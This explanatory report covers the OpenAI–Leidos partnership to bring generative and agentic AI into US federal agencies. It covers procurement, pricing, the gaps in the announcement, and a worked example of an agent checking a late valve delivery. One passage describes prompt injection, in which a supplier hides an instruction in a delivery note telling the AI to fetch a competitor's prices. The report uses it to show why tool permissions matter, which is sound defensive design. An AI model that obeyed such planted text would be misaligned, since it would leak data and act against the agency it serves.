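# The OpenAI and Leidos partnership to deploy AI in US federal agencies

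## Who are OpenAI and Leidos, and how does the US government buy AI?

On 22 January 2026, OpenAI and Leidos announced a partnership to put AI into the working processes of US federal agencies. OpenAI makes ChatGPT and the AI models behind it. Leidos, a large government contractor, builds or runs many of the systems that agencies use to do their work, from air traffic control to veterans' medical examinations. The companies said they would go beyond general access to ChatGPT, which each participating agency could already get for a dollar. They named no agency, contract or price, so any assessment of the partnership has to start from the public record on the two companies and on how the government buys AI.

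Their plan covers two kinds of AI. Generative AI produces text, code, images or other content in answer to a person's request, and the person decides what to do with it. An AI agent uses software tools to carry out a task of several steps with limited human supervision. It might open a claim file, look up a record in another database, draft a letter and put the draft in a reviewer's queue. If people or ordinary software do the remaining steps of the job, the whole process is an agentic workflow. Contractors use "mission" to mean the work an agency exists to do, such as screening cargo or deciding benefit claims, as opposed to the emails and memos that every office produces.

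### Leidos

Leidos is a systems integrator, a contractor that combines products from several suppliers into one working system for a customer. On many jobs it is also the prime contractor, the company that holds the contract with the agency and is responsible for its subcontractors and suppliers. On others it is a subcontractor.

The physicist Robert Beyster founded the company in 1969. According to Leidos' *Form 10-K* (2026), its annual report to the US securities regulator, it had about 47,000 employees at the start of January 2026 and revenue of $17.2 billion in its 2025 financial year. US government contracts accounted for 87% of that revenue. The intelligence agencies and the Department of War (the administration's name for the Department of Defense since September 2025) together accounted for 49%. About 53% of the staff hold security clearances, a practical advantage when installing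 software in places that uncleared engineers may not enter.

Leidos reports its business in four segments:

| Segment | 2025 revenue | Share | Main work |
|---|---|---|---|
| National Security & Digital | $7.6 billion | 44% | Agency IT, cyber operations, intelligence analysis, national security software |
| Health & Civil | $5.1 billion | 30% | Medical examinations, health records, air traffic systems, research support |
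| Commercial & International | $2.3 billion | 13% | Power grid engineering, airport and border scanners, work for the UK and Australia |
| Defense Systems | $2.2 billion | 13% | Uncrewed vessels, air defence, radar, sensors, space payloads |

Leidos's health work is an example of what an integrator does. Leidos delivers the electronic health record that military and veterans' hospitals share, but it did not write all the software. Part of its job is to make one supplier's patient record work with other suppliers' dental records and image archives. It also runs clinics and a network of health providers that examine veterans for the Department of Veterans Affairs (VA), which uses the examinations when deciding disability claims. Outside health care, Leidos supplies air traffic control systems to the Federal Aviation Administration.

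In January 2026, Leidos still owned its airport-screening business. It had more than 30,000 scanners and detectors in over 120 countries and was the main supplier of mobile inspection systems to Customs and Border Protection. On 5 October 2026, Leidos announced that it had completed a deal to put its security-screening business into a joint venture under the Analogic brand. Any AI project at an airport checkpoint would now involve that joint venture, in which Leidos keeps a minority stake.

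The contracts are large and often cover routine work, which is what makes them attractive to companies selling automation. Smith (2026), in *Leidos Lifts 2026 Guidance After Q2 Revenue Climbs 7 Percent to $4.6B*, lists the main awards of that spring. They include $456 million over four years to run Military OneSource, a counselling, tax and relocation service for military families, and up to $325 million to continue medical and dental examinations for reservists. Both jobs presumably involve a lot of scheduling, form-filling and record-checking, but neither award is evidence that OpenAI's models are used for that work.

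### How an agency places an order

A federal agency that wants something new can run a competition for a single contract, but Leidos says bidding and selection can take a year or more. Agencies therefore rely on arrangements that settle the terms in advance. Under an indefinite-delivery, indefinite-quantity contract (IDIQ), one or more contractors agree to general terms, and the agency then issues "task orders" for specific work. If only one contractor holds the IDIQ, it receives every order. As a small example, in June 2026 Leidos held a new five-year IDIQ from Customs and Border Protection for up to 100 vehicle-mounted inspection systems, with a ceiling of $270 million.

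A second shortcut is the Schedule, a catalogue of approved suppliers and agreed prices kept by the General Services Administration (GSA). GSA handles much of the government's common purchasing, from office space to software. The third is the "other transaction" agreement, which is exempt from most procurement rules. The Department of War may use it for research, prototypes and production that follows from a prototype.

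These routes help explain why a model maker might want an integrator as a partner. An agency that already has a suitable Leidos contract could, in principle, order AI work as another task under it, if the work fell within the contract's scope. This is an inference from how the contracts operate, because the companies have not named a contract they intend to use. OpenAI's best-documented federal deals before January 2026 came through the other two routes.

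### OpenAI's government business before the deal

OpenAI launched OpenAI for Government on 16 June 2025 (OpenAI, 2025). Much of it brought existing work under a new name. The company already had arrangements with the national laboratories, the Air Force Research Laboratory, NASA, the National Institutes of Health and the Treasury, and it sold a version of its chatbot called ChatGPT Gov. The new unit offered federal, state and local governments its models in secure environments, hands-on support, advance notice of coming products and, for a few national security customers, custom models.

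Its first partnership was a pilot with the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office, under a contract with a $200 million ceiling. OpenAI's examples of the work were mostly administrative: easier access to health care for service members and their families, better use of data on programmes and purchasing, and "proactive cyber defense". The Department of Defense's daily notice of awards, *Contracts For Jun. 16, 2025* (2025), describes the scope more broadly, as developing prototypes for national security problems "in both warfighting and enterprise domains", where "enterprise" means the department's ordinary business.

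The notice also shows that the Pentagon obligated, or legally committed, $1,999,998 at the time of the award, which is 1% of the $200 million headline value. Nine months later, on 31 March 2026, total obligations were still about $2.0 million, according to HigherGov's *HQ08832590012*, a commercial copy of the federal contract record. It lists the agreement's potential value as $1,999,999 and shows the end date extended by a year to June 2027. So the $200 million is a limit on what the Pentagon might spend, and the public record up to March 2026 shows hardly any of it committed. Later changes, or a separate follow-on agreement, would normally appear on USAspending.gov, the government's spending database, unless the work is classified.

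### Seats, models and systems

An agency can buy roughly the same OpenAI model in three quite different forms. Take an office that decides disability claims.

An agency could buy seats, meaning ChatGPT accounts for its staff. A caseworker could then upload a medical report, ask for a summary, read it and copy whatever is useful into the case system. The agency needs to build almost nothing. But the basic chatbot isn't connected to the case system, so caseworkers have to move information between the two themselves, and the benefit depends on how often and how well each person uses the tool.

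Or the office could call the model through an API, an interface through which one program uses another. The agency's own software sends the medical report to OpenAI's model and receives the summary, perhaps thousands of times a night, without anyone typing. The supplier charges for both input and output by the token, a chunk of text that is often a short word or part of a longer one. Somebody still has to write the rest of the software, which picks the right documents, checks the answers, keeps a log and deals with failures.

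When an agency commissions a system, it pays an integrator to connect the model to the case files, control which records the model can access, decide where a human must approve a step, test the system and keep it running. The Leidos partnership is an arrangement of this kind. The agency buys a working process, and the prime contractor is responsible for all the parts, including the model it bought from another company. This is the slowest and most expensive way to start, but it lets an AI agent do the most, because an agent needs tools and permission to use them.

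Ready-made products fall somewhere in between. GSA has negotiated a 40% discount on software from CORAS that includes agentic workflows, which the supplier describes as having "a person approving every result". An agency can order such a product from the Schedule as it would order a spreadsheet program, but someone still has to adapt it to the agency's own records.

### OneGov: from one dollar to a meter

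Most federal employees who have used ChatGPT at work probably got it through a per-user license, or seat, and OneGov is the main reason. Under OneGov, GSA negotiates software prices for the whole federal government, whereas agencies used to bargain separately. By the summer of 2025, it had produced discounts from Oracle, Google, Adobe and Salesforce, among others, according to the trade site MeriTalk.

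In August 2025 GSA announced that each participating federal agency could have ChatGPT Enterprise, the version for large organisations, for a year for a total of $1, however many people worked there. The previous contract price was $191 per user per year, according to the Washington Examiner's *GSA partners with OpenAI to give federal agencies access to ChatGPT*. At that rate, 10,000 accounts would have cost $1.91 million. The offer included training and unlimited use of OpenAI's advanced models for an additional 60 days, which suggests that limits applied outside that period.

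The following month, Elon Musk's company xAI undercut OpenAI with a price of $0.42 per organisation (GSA, 2025). Prices this low are plainly not meant to cover the cost of the service. The obvious commercial motive is that staff who get used to a tool are likely to want to keep it. Laura Stanton, the acting head of GSA's purchasing arm, later said that agencies had wanted to try the technology before committing to a long acquisition.

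The dollar deal was in force when OpenAI and Leidos announced their partnership, and it ended on 30 September 2026. FedScoop's *OpenAI, GSA strike OneGov deal for ChatGPT through 2028* reports that Google's and Anthropic's OneGov offers were due to expire the same day and that no renewals had been announced as of mid-September.

OpenAI's replacement runs for 27 months, from 1 October 2026 to 31 December 2028. OpenAI's *Expanding AI access and cyber defense* (2026) says that the company will waive the standard licence fee of $15 per user per month and halve the normal price of usage. State, local and tribal governments get the same offer. GSA added that the offer requires no minimum order or spending commitment, and that the discount also covers models in environments authorised under FedRAMP, the government's security programme for cloud services. Agencies can buy directly, through a reseller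 or through a cloud marketplace.

GSA credits its OneGov AI agreements with saving about $1.4 billion and giving roughly 3.5 million federal employees access to AI tools, which works out to about $400 per employee. GSA did not explain in its announcement how it calculated the savings. If it compared the agreements with list prices, much of the $1.4 billion is money that agencies would never have spent.

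The two OpenAI deals are nearly opposite for an agency's budget. Under the first, the agency paid a dollar however much its staff used ChatGPT, and OpenAI covered the cost of heavy use. Under the second, unused accounts are free and the agency pays for every token, at half price, so it has to predict usage to budget for it.

Suppose an agency has 10,000 users, and each uses $20 worth of tokens a month at the normal price. The discount cuts that to $10, so the agency pays $1.2 million a year. If the staff then begin handing whole tasks to agents and usage rises tenfold, the annual bill becomes $12 million with the same staff and discount, because the discount halves the price of each token but doesn't limit how many are used. A tenfold rise is plausible because an agent calls the model again at each step, and each call usually includes much of what the agent has already read and done.

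An agency can absorb this less easily than a company can, because the law forbids it to spend more than Congress has appropriated. The new terms also took effect on the first day of the government's 2027 financial year, three weeks after they were announced and long after agencies had sent Congress their budget requests for that year. OpenAI is offering spending controls and usage estimates, and a careful agency will presumably set a cap. But people lose access when the cap is reached, which is awkward if a daily process depends on the tool.

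GSA promises "more than two years of stable, discounted pricing", but a 50% discount keeps an agency's price stable only if OpenAI's normal prices don't change. Neither party said in its announcement whether the agreement freezes those prices. Readers can check the detailed terms on GSA's Schedule. Actual spending should appear over time on USAspending.gov, though purchases through a reseller may be listed under the reseller's name.

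GSA and OpenAI also did not say whether the half-price rate applies when a contractor's system calls the models on an agency's behalf. That could matter more than the free licences for a partnership that is supposed to run AI agents as part of agencies' work.

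## What did the companies announce, and what did they leave out?

Leidos issued a press release on Thursday 22 January 2026, after the companies shared the news with FedScoop, a government technology trade site. The release is a few paragraphs long, and ASDNews' *Leidos, OpenAI Deploying AI to Transform Federal Operations* (2026) reprints its body. FedScoop's *OpenAI, Leidos partner to deploy AI for federal agency missions* adds interviews with Joseph Larson, OpenAI's vice president of government, and Ron Keesing, Leidos's chief AI officer.

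The companies described three separate activities. They plan to put OpenAI's models into customers' work, and engineers from both companies will work together on particular agency tasks. The third is Leidos's own use of the models, the only activity clearly under way in January 2026.

### The plan for customers

The headline of the release refers to "Deploying AI", but the text says only that the companies "plan on integrating" generative and agentic AI into customers' "core workflows" in four markets: digital modernization, health services, national security and infrastructure, and defense. Leidos didn't define a core workflow, but the term presumably means a process that an agency can't do without, such as working through a queue of claims.

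The four markets named in the release barely narrow the plan's scope, because together they cover more or less everything Leidos sells. They roughly match the four new segments Leidos adopted for its financial reporting at the start of 2026, which are Intelligence & Digital, Health, Homeland and Defense. Leidos' *Form 10-Q* (2026), a quarterly report to the securities regulator, shows that these segments brought in $4.38 billion of the company's $4.40 billion revenue in the first quarter.

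Leidos also called the four markets the foundations of NorthStar 2030, its growth strategy. In its annual report, filed less than four weeks later, it listed five pillars of growth instead: health services it manages, software for agencies' missions, IT modernisation with cyber work, energy infrastructure, and space and maritime work. Readers can't tell from either list which programmes the companies had in mind.

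Larson told FedScoop that OpenAI wanted to go beyond supplying ChatGPT Enterprise, which agencies could already get through OneGov, and work on "more advanced mission areas". He said agencies increasingly ask how to apply AI to the problems that matter most to them. That is a seller's account of demand, and he didn't name an agency that had placed an order.

### Leidos's own use

Leidos said that "thousands" of its employees use ChatGPT and OpenAI's API Platform every day. It has about 47,000 staff, so that could be anywhere from about 4% of them (2,000 people) to about a fifth (close to 10,000). Leidos didn't separate the people who type questions into ChatGPT from the programmers who build software on the API, so it's unclear how much of the use involves agents. Ted Tanner, the chief technology officer, said Leidos was developing custom agentic workflows that make it "noticeably more efficient",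 but he gave no measurements.

Keesing said the idea for the partnership came partly from this internal use, which Leidos saw a chance to extend to the public sector. He said Leidos chose OpenAI because people already use ChatGPT at home and take to it easily at work. That familiarity is a reason to expect staff to adopt a chatbot, but it's a weaker reason to expect an agent to handle an agency's case files well, which depends on much more than whether people like using it.

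On an earnings call the following month, Leidos's chief executive, Tom Bell, also described using AI internally first and then bringing it to customers. Bell wanted Leidos to be "the beta tester" of AI that makes organisations faster, according to Washington Technology's *Leidos seeks to be the government's 'beta tester' for artificial intelligence* (2026). He had assigned a senior manager, Will Johnson, to cut Leidos's own costs, particularly with AI, and then help apply the results to what the company sells. If Leidos follows that order, it could be using AI heavily well before anything reaches an agency.

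### Joint engineering

Keesing gave the clearest account of joint engineering in his interview. He said engineers from the two companies would work closely together on tasks specific to an agency's mission. Leidos would respond to customer requests, but the companies were also working "in anticipation of those needs" to develop solutions and show customers what AI agents can do.

So at least some of the work comes before any agency places an order. A Leidos team might build a demonstration and take it to an agency, hoping for a contract. This is a normal way to sell to the government, but it makes the partnership hard for outsiders to track, because federal spending records don't include demonstrations that Leidos pays for.

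FedScoop also reported that the partnership would combine OpenAI's models with Leidos's data and knowledge of how agencies work. Neither company specified which data. Leidos has its own business records, but it also handles a great deal of information for agencies, and an agency would want to know which of the two would reach the models. Tanner said only that the models would run in a "secure configuration" designed to protect Leidos's data and its customers' data.

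### Which uses were real and which were possible

The companies mentioned six specific uses, and only one of them appears both as Leidos's own work and as a suggestion for agencies:

| Use | Leidos's own work, according to Tanner | Possible public-sector use, according to Keesing |
|---|---|---|
| Global threat assessments | Yes | Not mentioned |
| Deepfake detection | Yes | Not mentioned |
| Supply chain monitoring | Yes | Yes |
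| Reporting | Not mentioned | Yes |
| Analytics | Not mentioned | Yes |
| Issue detection | Not mentioned | Yes |

Tanner gave his three examples at the end of a statement about tools for Leidos employees. He said Leidos was "integrating" OpenAI's models with its own AI tools to speed up this knowledge work, so even this integration was unfinished.

Leidos sells intelligence analysis to the intelligence agencies, so a "global threat assessment" might be a study of risks to its own offices or a product for a customer. The surrounding sentences suggest internal work, but Tanner didn't rule out the other reading. If some of the assessments go to customers, OpenAI's models may already have contributed to work that agencies pay for, even if no agency has bought an AI system.

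Keesing's examples are broader. "Analytics" and "issue detection" could describe almost any software that searches records for something unusual. He offered his examples as potential uses and didn't say that an agency had tried any of them with OpenAI's models.

### "Benefit" and "access"

According to the release, "every Leidos customer will benefit" because Leidos employees use OpenAI's tools to automate internal work and to design and deliver products faster. FedScoop paraphrased this as "giving every Leidos customer access" to the company's automation, product design and delivery. That is a very different claim, because customers can benefit from Leidos's internal automation without having access to it.

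Suppose a Leidos programmer who maintains hospital software uses ChatGPT to write tests, and finishes a repair in two days instead of four. The hospital benefits from the faster repair, but no doctor there has used an OpenAI model, and the hospital's software doesn't contain one.

Access would mean that a customer such as a hospital had a tool to log into, or a model that its own software could call. Someone would have to pay for that, approve its security and train the staff. Taken literally, FedScoop's paraphrase means that every Leidos customer, from the Federal Aviation Administration to the VA, would gain AI tools through one announcement, when OpenAI was still in the final stages of getting FedRAMP approval. The original claim is much weaker. It would be true even if no agency ever used an OpenAI model through Leidos, as long as Leidos's own staff worked faster and customers got some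 of the benefit.

The original sentence is also badly worded, which may explain the confusion. It begins with "building OpenAI innovation into their core operational systems", where "their" could refer to the customers or to Leidos. Grammatically, it refers to the customers, so the phrase would repeat the plan to put AI into customers' workflows. FedScoop took it to refer to Leidos. Under either reading, Leidos did not promise every customer access to its tools.

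### What is missing

The companies gave no price, contract number, agency, model name, timetable or measure of success. They also didn't say whether the partnership is exclusive.

Both companies have disclosed customers and contract values elsewhere. When OpenAI announced its Pentagon pilot in June 2025, it named the office and the $200 million ceiling. Leidos gave a value of $95 million for a contract to modernise Pentagon logistics with AI, cloud computing and new software. The lack of such details in January suggests that there was no new award to announce, but doesn't prove it, since an agency could have ordered AI work under an existing Leidos contract or a classified one. Readers can check USAspending.gov, although the description of an order to Leidos may not mention whose model it uses.

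Tanner said only that the models were OpenAI's "most powerful". That description goes out of date with each new release, and an agency needs to know exactly which model it is testing because results for one may not hold for the next. GDIT, the information technology arm of General Dynamics, was more precise about its own partnership with OpenAI. According to ExecutiveBiz, it named GPT-5.6 as an example of the models it would use for agents and said it would use Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, to modernise old government software.

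Without a timetable or measures, the partnership will be difficult to judge later. A useful target, which an outsider could check, might be to cut the average time to process a certain kind of case from 40 days to 30 within a year, with no more errors than before. Larson described the aim as "efficiency, resilience and public service", but nobody can tell whether an agency has improved in these areas unless someone first records how well it was doing without the AI.

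As for exclusivity, there is good evidence that neither company is tied to the other across the federal market. Leidos had announced a partnership with Microsoft on generative AI back in 2023, and in February 2026 Bell told investors that Leidos would serve its customers "no matter which model of AI they want to embrace", as Washington Technology reported. OpenAI, for its part, signed up several of Leidos's rivals:

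- In May 2026 it announced a collaboration with Accenture Federal Services that included a laboratory for AI agents.
- In June it added Booz Allen Hamilton, as Lyons-Burt (2026), in *Booz Allen Hamilton, OpenAI Team Up to Accelerate Secure AI*, reported.
- In August it added IBM, according to Edwards (2026), in *IBM, OpenAI Partner to Advance Secure AI for Government*.

Leidos lists all three among its principal competitors, along with GDIT's parent company, General Dynamics. The companies haven't published their agreement, so it could still contain a narrower promise, such as one about a product they develop together.

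The Booz Allen announcement also shows how little Leidos disclosed about what it gets from OpenAI. Lyons-Burt reports that Booz Allen's engineers receive technical support, specialised training and information about OpenAI's future products. Leidos may well receive the same things, but none of them appear in the January release.

### The legal notice

Leidos attached a notice about "forward-looking statements" to its release, which ASDNews left out of its reprint. Publicly traded companies routinely use such notices, and Leidos has a long one at the front of its annual report, so the notice isn't a sign that the company privately doubted the plan.

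The notice has a legal effect under the U.S. Code's *§ 78u–5*, which counts management's "plans and objectives" for future operations, including plans for products and services, as forward-looking statements. If such a statement turns out to be wrong and an investor sues, the company has a defence if it labelled the statement as forward-looking and gave meaningful warnings about what could change the results. Even without those warnings, the investor has to prove that the company knew the statement was false or misleading. The section also doesn't require the company to update a forward-looking statement.

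The plan to integrate AI into customers' workflows clearly fits this definition. The promise that every customer "will benefit" very probably does too, since Leidos gives "will" and "plans" as examples of words that identify forward-looking statements. The claim that thousands of employees now use OpenAI's tools is a statement of present fact, which the defence isn't meant to cover. That is one reason to give it more weight than the rest of the release.

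This law wouldn't require Leidos to disclose that the companies had dropped the customer plan, so a lack of news after January 2026 doesn't show whether the work went ahead or stopped.

### How later accounts changed the story

Some reporters kept the companies' caution. Cheng (2026), in *Leidos, OpenAI Partner To Deploy AI Across Federal Agencies*, a brief for Bloomberg Government, retained the words "plan on integrating". Others made the plan sound more definite:

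- WashingtonExec's *Leidos Taps OpenAI to Bring AI into Federal Mission Work* (2026), published three days after the release, has the companies saying that they "will integrate" the AI.
- ExecutiveBiz's *Leidos, OpenAI Partner on AI Deployment for Federal Operations* has Tanner adding that the models "are being deployed in secure environments". Tanner mentioned a secure configuration but didn't say that anyone was deploying the models at an agency.
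- AllMind's *Leidos And OpenAI Partner To Bring Generative And Agentic AI*, an investment analysis, turns threat assessment, supply chain monitoring and deepfake detection into "customer-facing solutions". It also speculates about contracts worth $300 million to $600 million in extra revenue by the 2027 financial year, although the companies had published no figures that could support such an estimate.
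- Mugglehead's *OpenAI teams up with Leidos to deploy AI across U.S. federal agencies* (2026) has a heading that credits both companies with launching OpenAI for Government. The article underneath correctly says that OpenAI had launched it before the Leidos deal.

Some later accounts list specific projects: OpenAI models on air-gapped systems (computers with no connection to outside networks), training for the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA), and the processing of veterans' claims. None of these is in the release, and neither Larson nor Keesing mentions any of them in FedScoop's article.

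Such claims might come from misreading related facts. A "secure configuration" can be misreported as an air gap, although an ordinary cloud service can also be secure. FEMA is part of the Department of Homeland Security, which is a Leidos customer. Leidos examines veterans for the VA, but the VA decides their claims, and Leidos did not say that OpenAI's models had any part in the exams or the decisions. The January announcement is not evidence for any of the three projects. They could still exist, and evidence for one could be a contract, an agency statement or an entry in the agency's public inventory of AI uses.

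## How would an AI agent do an agency's work?

The companies haven't published a design for any agentic workflow, so the best guide to how one might work is OpenAI's developer documentation. The example below is supply chain monitoring, chosen because it is the only use that Tanner and Keesing both mentioned. Leidos might build a real system quite differently.

OpenAI's *A practical guide to building agents* describes an agent as a language model with instructions and tools it can use. The system counts as an agent because the model's output determines what happens next. A program that has a model summarize every delivery note, then always files the summary in the same place, isn't an agent by this definition.

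Suppose a military depot orders 200 hydraulic valves, due on 1 June. They arrive on 9 June with a certificate that lists a factory in Tulsa as the maker. The original contract allows only a factory in Dayton, but an amendment in the contract file lets the supplier use the Tulsa factory once an inspector has tested a sample from it. Nobody has tested a sample, so the right response is to hold the valves and test one.

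An agentic workflow for this case might divide the work as follows:

| Step | The model | Ordinary software | What the integrator builds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Nothing | Compares due dates with deliveries each night and opens a case | A link to the delivery records and a rule for what counts as late |
| First records | Nothing | Fetches the contract, supplier and inspection records by order number | Read-only links to each system |
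| Plan | Compares the records and lists what to check | Sends the model its instructions, the records and a list of tools | Instructions based on the agency's procedures |
| Tool calls | Requests a document search or database query | Runs the request and returns the result | The tools, and limits on what each can reach |
| Draft | Writes a finding with its sources | Checks that each cited document exists | A standard format and automatic checks |
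| Approval | Requests a hold on the valves | Pauses and shows the request to a reviewer | A review screen and a list of actions that need approval |
| Update and log | Nothing | Places the hold and records every step | Permission to change that one field, and the log |

### From the alert to a plan

The workflow starts without any AI, because a simple rule is enough to establish that 9 June is later than 1 June. OpenAI's guide recommends agents for work that involves judgement, unwieldy rules or a lot of free text, and ordinary software for the rest. The rule also determines which cases reach the agent. If it checks only dates, valves that arrive on time with a forged certificate will go into stock without the agent reviewing them.

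Ordinary software can also fetch the first records, since it already has the order number. OpenAI's developer guide *Function calling* advises against making a model fill in values the developer's code already has. A model that had to copy out a long contract number might get a digit wrong and read another supplier's file.

The model then receives the records and its instructions. OpenAI suggests basing the instructions on an organisation's existing procedures, broken into small steps, with directions for unusual cases. Here, one instruction might be to look for an amendment whenever the certificate and the contract name different factories. If the agency's written procedure is out of date, the agent will probably apply it to every case, whereas an experienced clerk would know to ignore it.

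Given the mismatch between Tulsa and Dayton, the model might plan to search for an amendment, check the Tulsa factory's inspections and then draft a finding. It can revise the plan after each result. The most worrying failure is stopping too early, for example by finding the amendment and concluding that Tulsa is allowed without checking whether anyone tested a sample. An agent can also repeat the same steps without making progress, so developers usually limit the number of turns it can take.

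### How the model uses tools

The model relies on the developer's software to open a contract file or query a database. The software sends the model a list of tools, each with a name, a description and the values it needs. To use one, the model returns a "tool call", a short piece of structured text with the tool's name and values. The software runs the tool and sends the result back in a new request, and the model then either answers or makes another call.

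To check on inspections, the model might call a tool named "find_inspections" with the Tulsa factory and the valve's part number. The agency's software turns this call into a database query and runs it with its own credentials, so the model never has the database password. The software then returns the result, in this case that no records match.

This arrangement lets the integrator enforce permissions in the tool, which is much safer than relying on the model to follow rules about access. Suppose a dishonest supplier hides an instruction in a delivery note for the AI to look up a competitor's prices. The model may follow it, a problem known as prompt injection. If the tool can read only the records for this contract, the request will still fail.

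OpenAI offers a "strict" setting that makes tool calls follow the required format, but a correctly formatted call can still contain the wrong factory. OpenAI recommends asking whether an intern could use each tool correctly with only the description given to the model. It also suggests starting with fewer than 20 tools, because models choose more accurately from a short list. A large logistics system could easily have hundreds of functions, so the integrator also has to decide which ones to leave out.

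### Finding the amendment

The amendment is harder to find than the inspection record because it may be a letter that doesn't contain the word "amendment". Finding relevant passages and giving them to a model is called retrieval. In the version that OpenAI offers developers, software splits each file into chunks and converts each chunk into a list of numbers that represents its meaning. It also converts the search request into numbers and returns the chunks whose numbers are closest to those of the request.

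OpenAI illustrates search by meaning with the question "When did we go to the moon?" A sentence about the first lunar landing in July 1969 has no words in common with the question but scores 65% for similarity of meaning. A sentence about eating moon cake shares more words with the question than any other candidate does, but scores only 28%. In the same way, a search for "approved change of factory" could find a letter of consent to "production at the Tulsa plant".

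A passage can score highly because it is similar to the request even if it isn't in force, so an unsigned draft amendment could score as well as the final one. Developers can raise the maximum number of results from the default of 10 to 50, but the search would still miss an amendment ranked 51st. The integrator can narrow the search by contract number or date if the files are labelled correctly. Deleted files can still appear in results for a short time.

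Document search is also a poor way to show that something doesn't exist. If it finds no inspection report, the report may not exist or the search may have missed it. An exact query of the inspection database is more reliable, though it still depends on inspectors entering their results. An agent that treats a failed search as proof that no inspection took place could wrongly accuse a supplier of breaking the contract.

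The integrator also has to choose where the search runs. OpenAI's *File search* describes a ready-made tool that OpenAI hosts and that requires uploading the files to OpenAI first. The integrator can instead build a search tool inside the agency's own systems and send the model only the passages the tool finds. Either way, some agency data reaches the model, so the system needs security approval.

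### How much the model can read

A model's context window limits how much text it can handle in one request, including the input, the output and any reasoning in between. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* lists a window of 1,050,000 tokens for that model, of which at most 922,000 can be input. That input limit is roughly 700,000 English words, which is plenty for one contract file but not for an agency's entire purchasing history. Descriptions of the agent's tools also take up some of the space.

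OpenAI's *Conversation state* explains that OpenAI can store the material from earlier steps and resend it with each request, but still bills for it every time. Suppose the agent starts with 30,000 tokens of records and makes six requests, adding 5,000 new tokens before each request after the first. The records and additions total 55,000 tokens, but the agency pays for 255,000 input tokens, before any discount for repeated text.

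For long tasks, OpenAI can compress earlier material into a shorter item that keeps the important parts. People can't read this item, and compression could drop a detail such as the sample-testing condition. The agency therefore needs its own copy of the original records and tool results to work out later why the agent reached a conclusion.

### The draft and the person who approves it

The agent might report that the valves arrived eight days late and came from Tulsa, which the amendment allows only after a sample test. It might add that the inspection database has no record of a test, and recommend that the depot hold the valves and test a sample.

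Each factual sentence should link to the passage or query result behind it. Ordinary software can check that the linked document exists and that the dates match, but it can't reliably determine whether the passage supports the sentence. For example, the finding "the supplier used an unapproved factory" could link to the real contract and still be misleading if it leaves out an amendment that approved the factory.

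The model then requests a hold. OpenAI's *Guardrails and human review* describes how a developer can mark a tool as needing approval. When the model calls that tool, the software pauses and saves its place. The work resumes once a person approves or rejects the action, even if the decision takes days. An inspector might test a sample in the meantime, so the software should check the database again before placing the hold.

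OpenAI suggests rating each tool as low, medium or high risk, based on whether it can change anything, whether the change is reversible, what permissions it needs and how much money is involved. Searching documents would be low risk. A hold is easy to lift but could delay a repair, so it might be medium risk. Cancelling the contract would be high risk, and the integrator might sensibly leave it out of the agent's tools.

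Where the integrator puts the checks also matters, because when several agents share the work, some of OpenAI's automatic checks apply only to the first or last agent. OpenAI therefore recommends putting checks next to the tool that makes the change. None of this helps much if the reviewer approves everything without reading it. Whatever level of human review the law requires, an amendment would be easier to review if the screen showed the certificate beside it instead of only the agent's summary.

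After approval, ordinary software updates the case system. OpenAI's guide says that if the system is too old to have an API, a model can operate its screens as a person would. The agency then doesn't have to replace the system, but a moved button or an unexpected pop-up could cause the agent to change the wrong thing.

The agent's log should show the model's version, its instructions, every tool call and result, the draft, and the name of the person who approved it. OpenAI includes this kind of record, known as tracing, in a sample design for an investment firm's assistant. OpenAI stores API responses for 30 days by default, but a dispute over a shipment can last much longer.

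### Testing the agent before anyone relies on it

The integrator checks whether all of this works with an evaluation set, a collection of test cases with agreed answers. OpenAI's *How evals drive the next chapter in AI for businesses* (2025) recommends that an organisation's experts write down the right output for dozens of example inputs, and that they include mistakes that are rare but expensive. The team then reads 50 to 100 outputs from an early version and sorts the errors by type.

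For the depot, the set might contain an ordinary late delivery, a forged certificate, two suppliers with nearly identical names and the Tulsa case. The test should examine the agent's steps as well as its answer. An agent that never found the amendment might still correctly recommend holding the valves, but it would make the same recommendation, wrongly, if the Tulsa factory had passed its inspection.

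An agency could test an agent on past decisions, but those decisions aren't always right. If clerks accepted 1,000 shipments and nobody examined the parts afterwards, some of the parts recorded as accepted may have been fakes. An agent that matched the clerks perfectly would repeat their mistakes. Experts would need to recheck at least some of the old cases, which would take time from the people an agency can least spare.

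The integrator has to keep the tests running after launch, because the models keep changing. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra and a cheaper model, Sol, in November 2026, and the depot would want to rerun its tests before switching to either. The testing tools also change. OpenAI's *Deprecations* lists 30 November 2026 as the scheduled shutdown date for its hosted testing service. OpenAI (2026) recommends replacing the service with Promptfoo, an open-source program. OpenAI had announced in March that it was buying the program's maker. In its instructions, OpenAI explains how to rebuild tests by hand and warns developers to verify any automatic grading before relying on it.

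### The same case with ChatGPT

In this case, a depot clerk could also upload the contract and the certificate to an ordinary ChatGPT account and ask for a comparison. ChatGPT would very likely spot that the factories don't match. But it couldn't take the amendment into account unless the clerk uploaded that too or ChatGPT was connected to the contract file. The clerk would still have to check the inspection database and place the hold.

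For ten unusual shipments a month, this is probably the better choice, partly because the clerk can phone the supplier if something looks odd. The agent becomes more attractive when there are thousands of similar cases and most of the delay comes from collecting records.

The distinction between the two products has also become less clear since the partnership began. OpenAI's *Introducing AgentKit* (2025), as updated in June 2026, recommends Workspace Agents, a feature of ChatGPT, for workflows that people can describe in plain language, and the Agents SDK, a toolkit for programmers, for workflows written as code. An agency may therefore not need an integrator for simple jobs. It is more likely to need one when an agent has to connect to old systems or change official records.

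### What Leidos would add, and who would own it

FedScoop reported that Leidos would contribute its data and, in Larson's words, its "understanding of the mission". In the valve case, that would include details that no general model could reliably infer. A delivery record may contain three dates, only one of which counts under the contract. The depot may ignore a two-day delay for office chairs but not for aircraft parts. Leidos might also know of past cases that experts judged correctly, which the integrator could use as tests or as examples in the instructions.

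Leidos plausibly has such knowledge because it has supported the Pentagon's property management system and its predecessor for more than 21 years. More than 50 agencies use the system to track over 80 million items worth more than $140 billion. People who have maintained it for years should know what its codes mean and where its records tend to be wrong. That experience would help build an agent, but it isn't evidence that the system uses OpenAI's models.

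Such a system contains records of government property, so it would be odd to call them Leidos's data just because Leidos maintains the software. Leidos is more likely to own its internal manuals and the tools it built at its own expense. Ownership is harder to determine for what Leidos and an agency produce together. If Leidos engineers turn an agency's procedures into instructions and its past decisions into an evaluation set, either side could reasonably claim the result.

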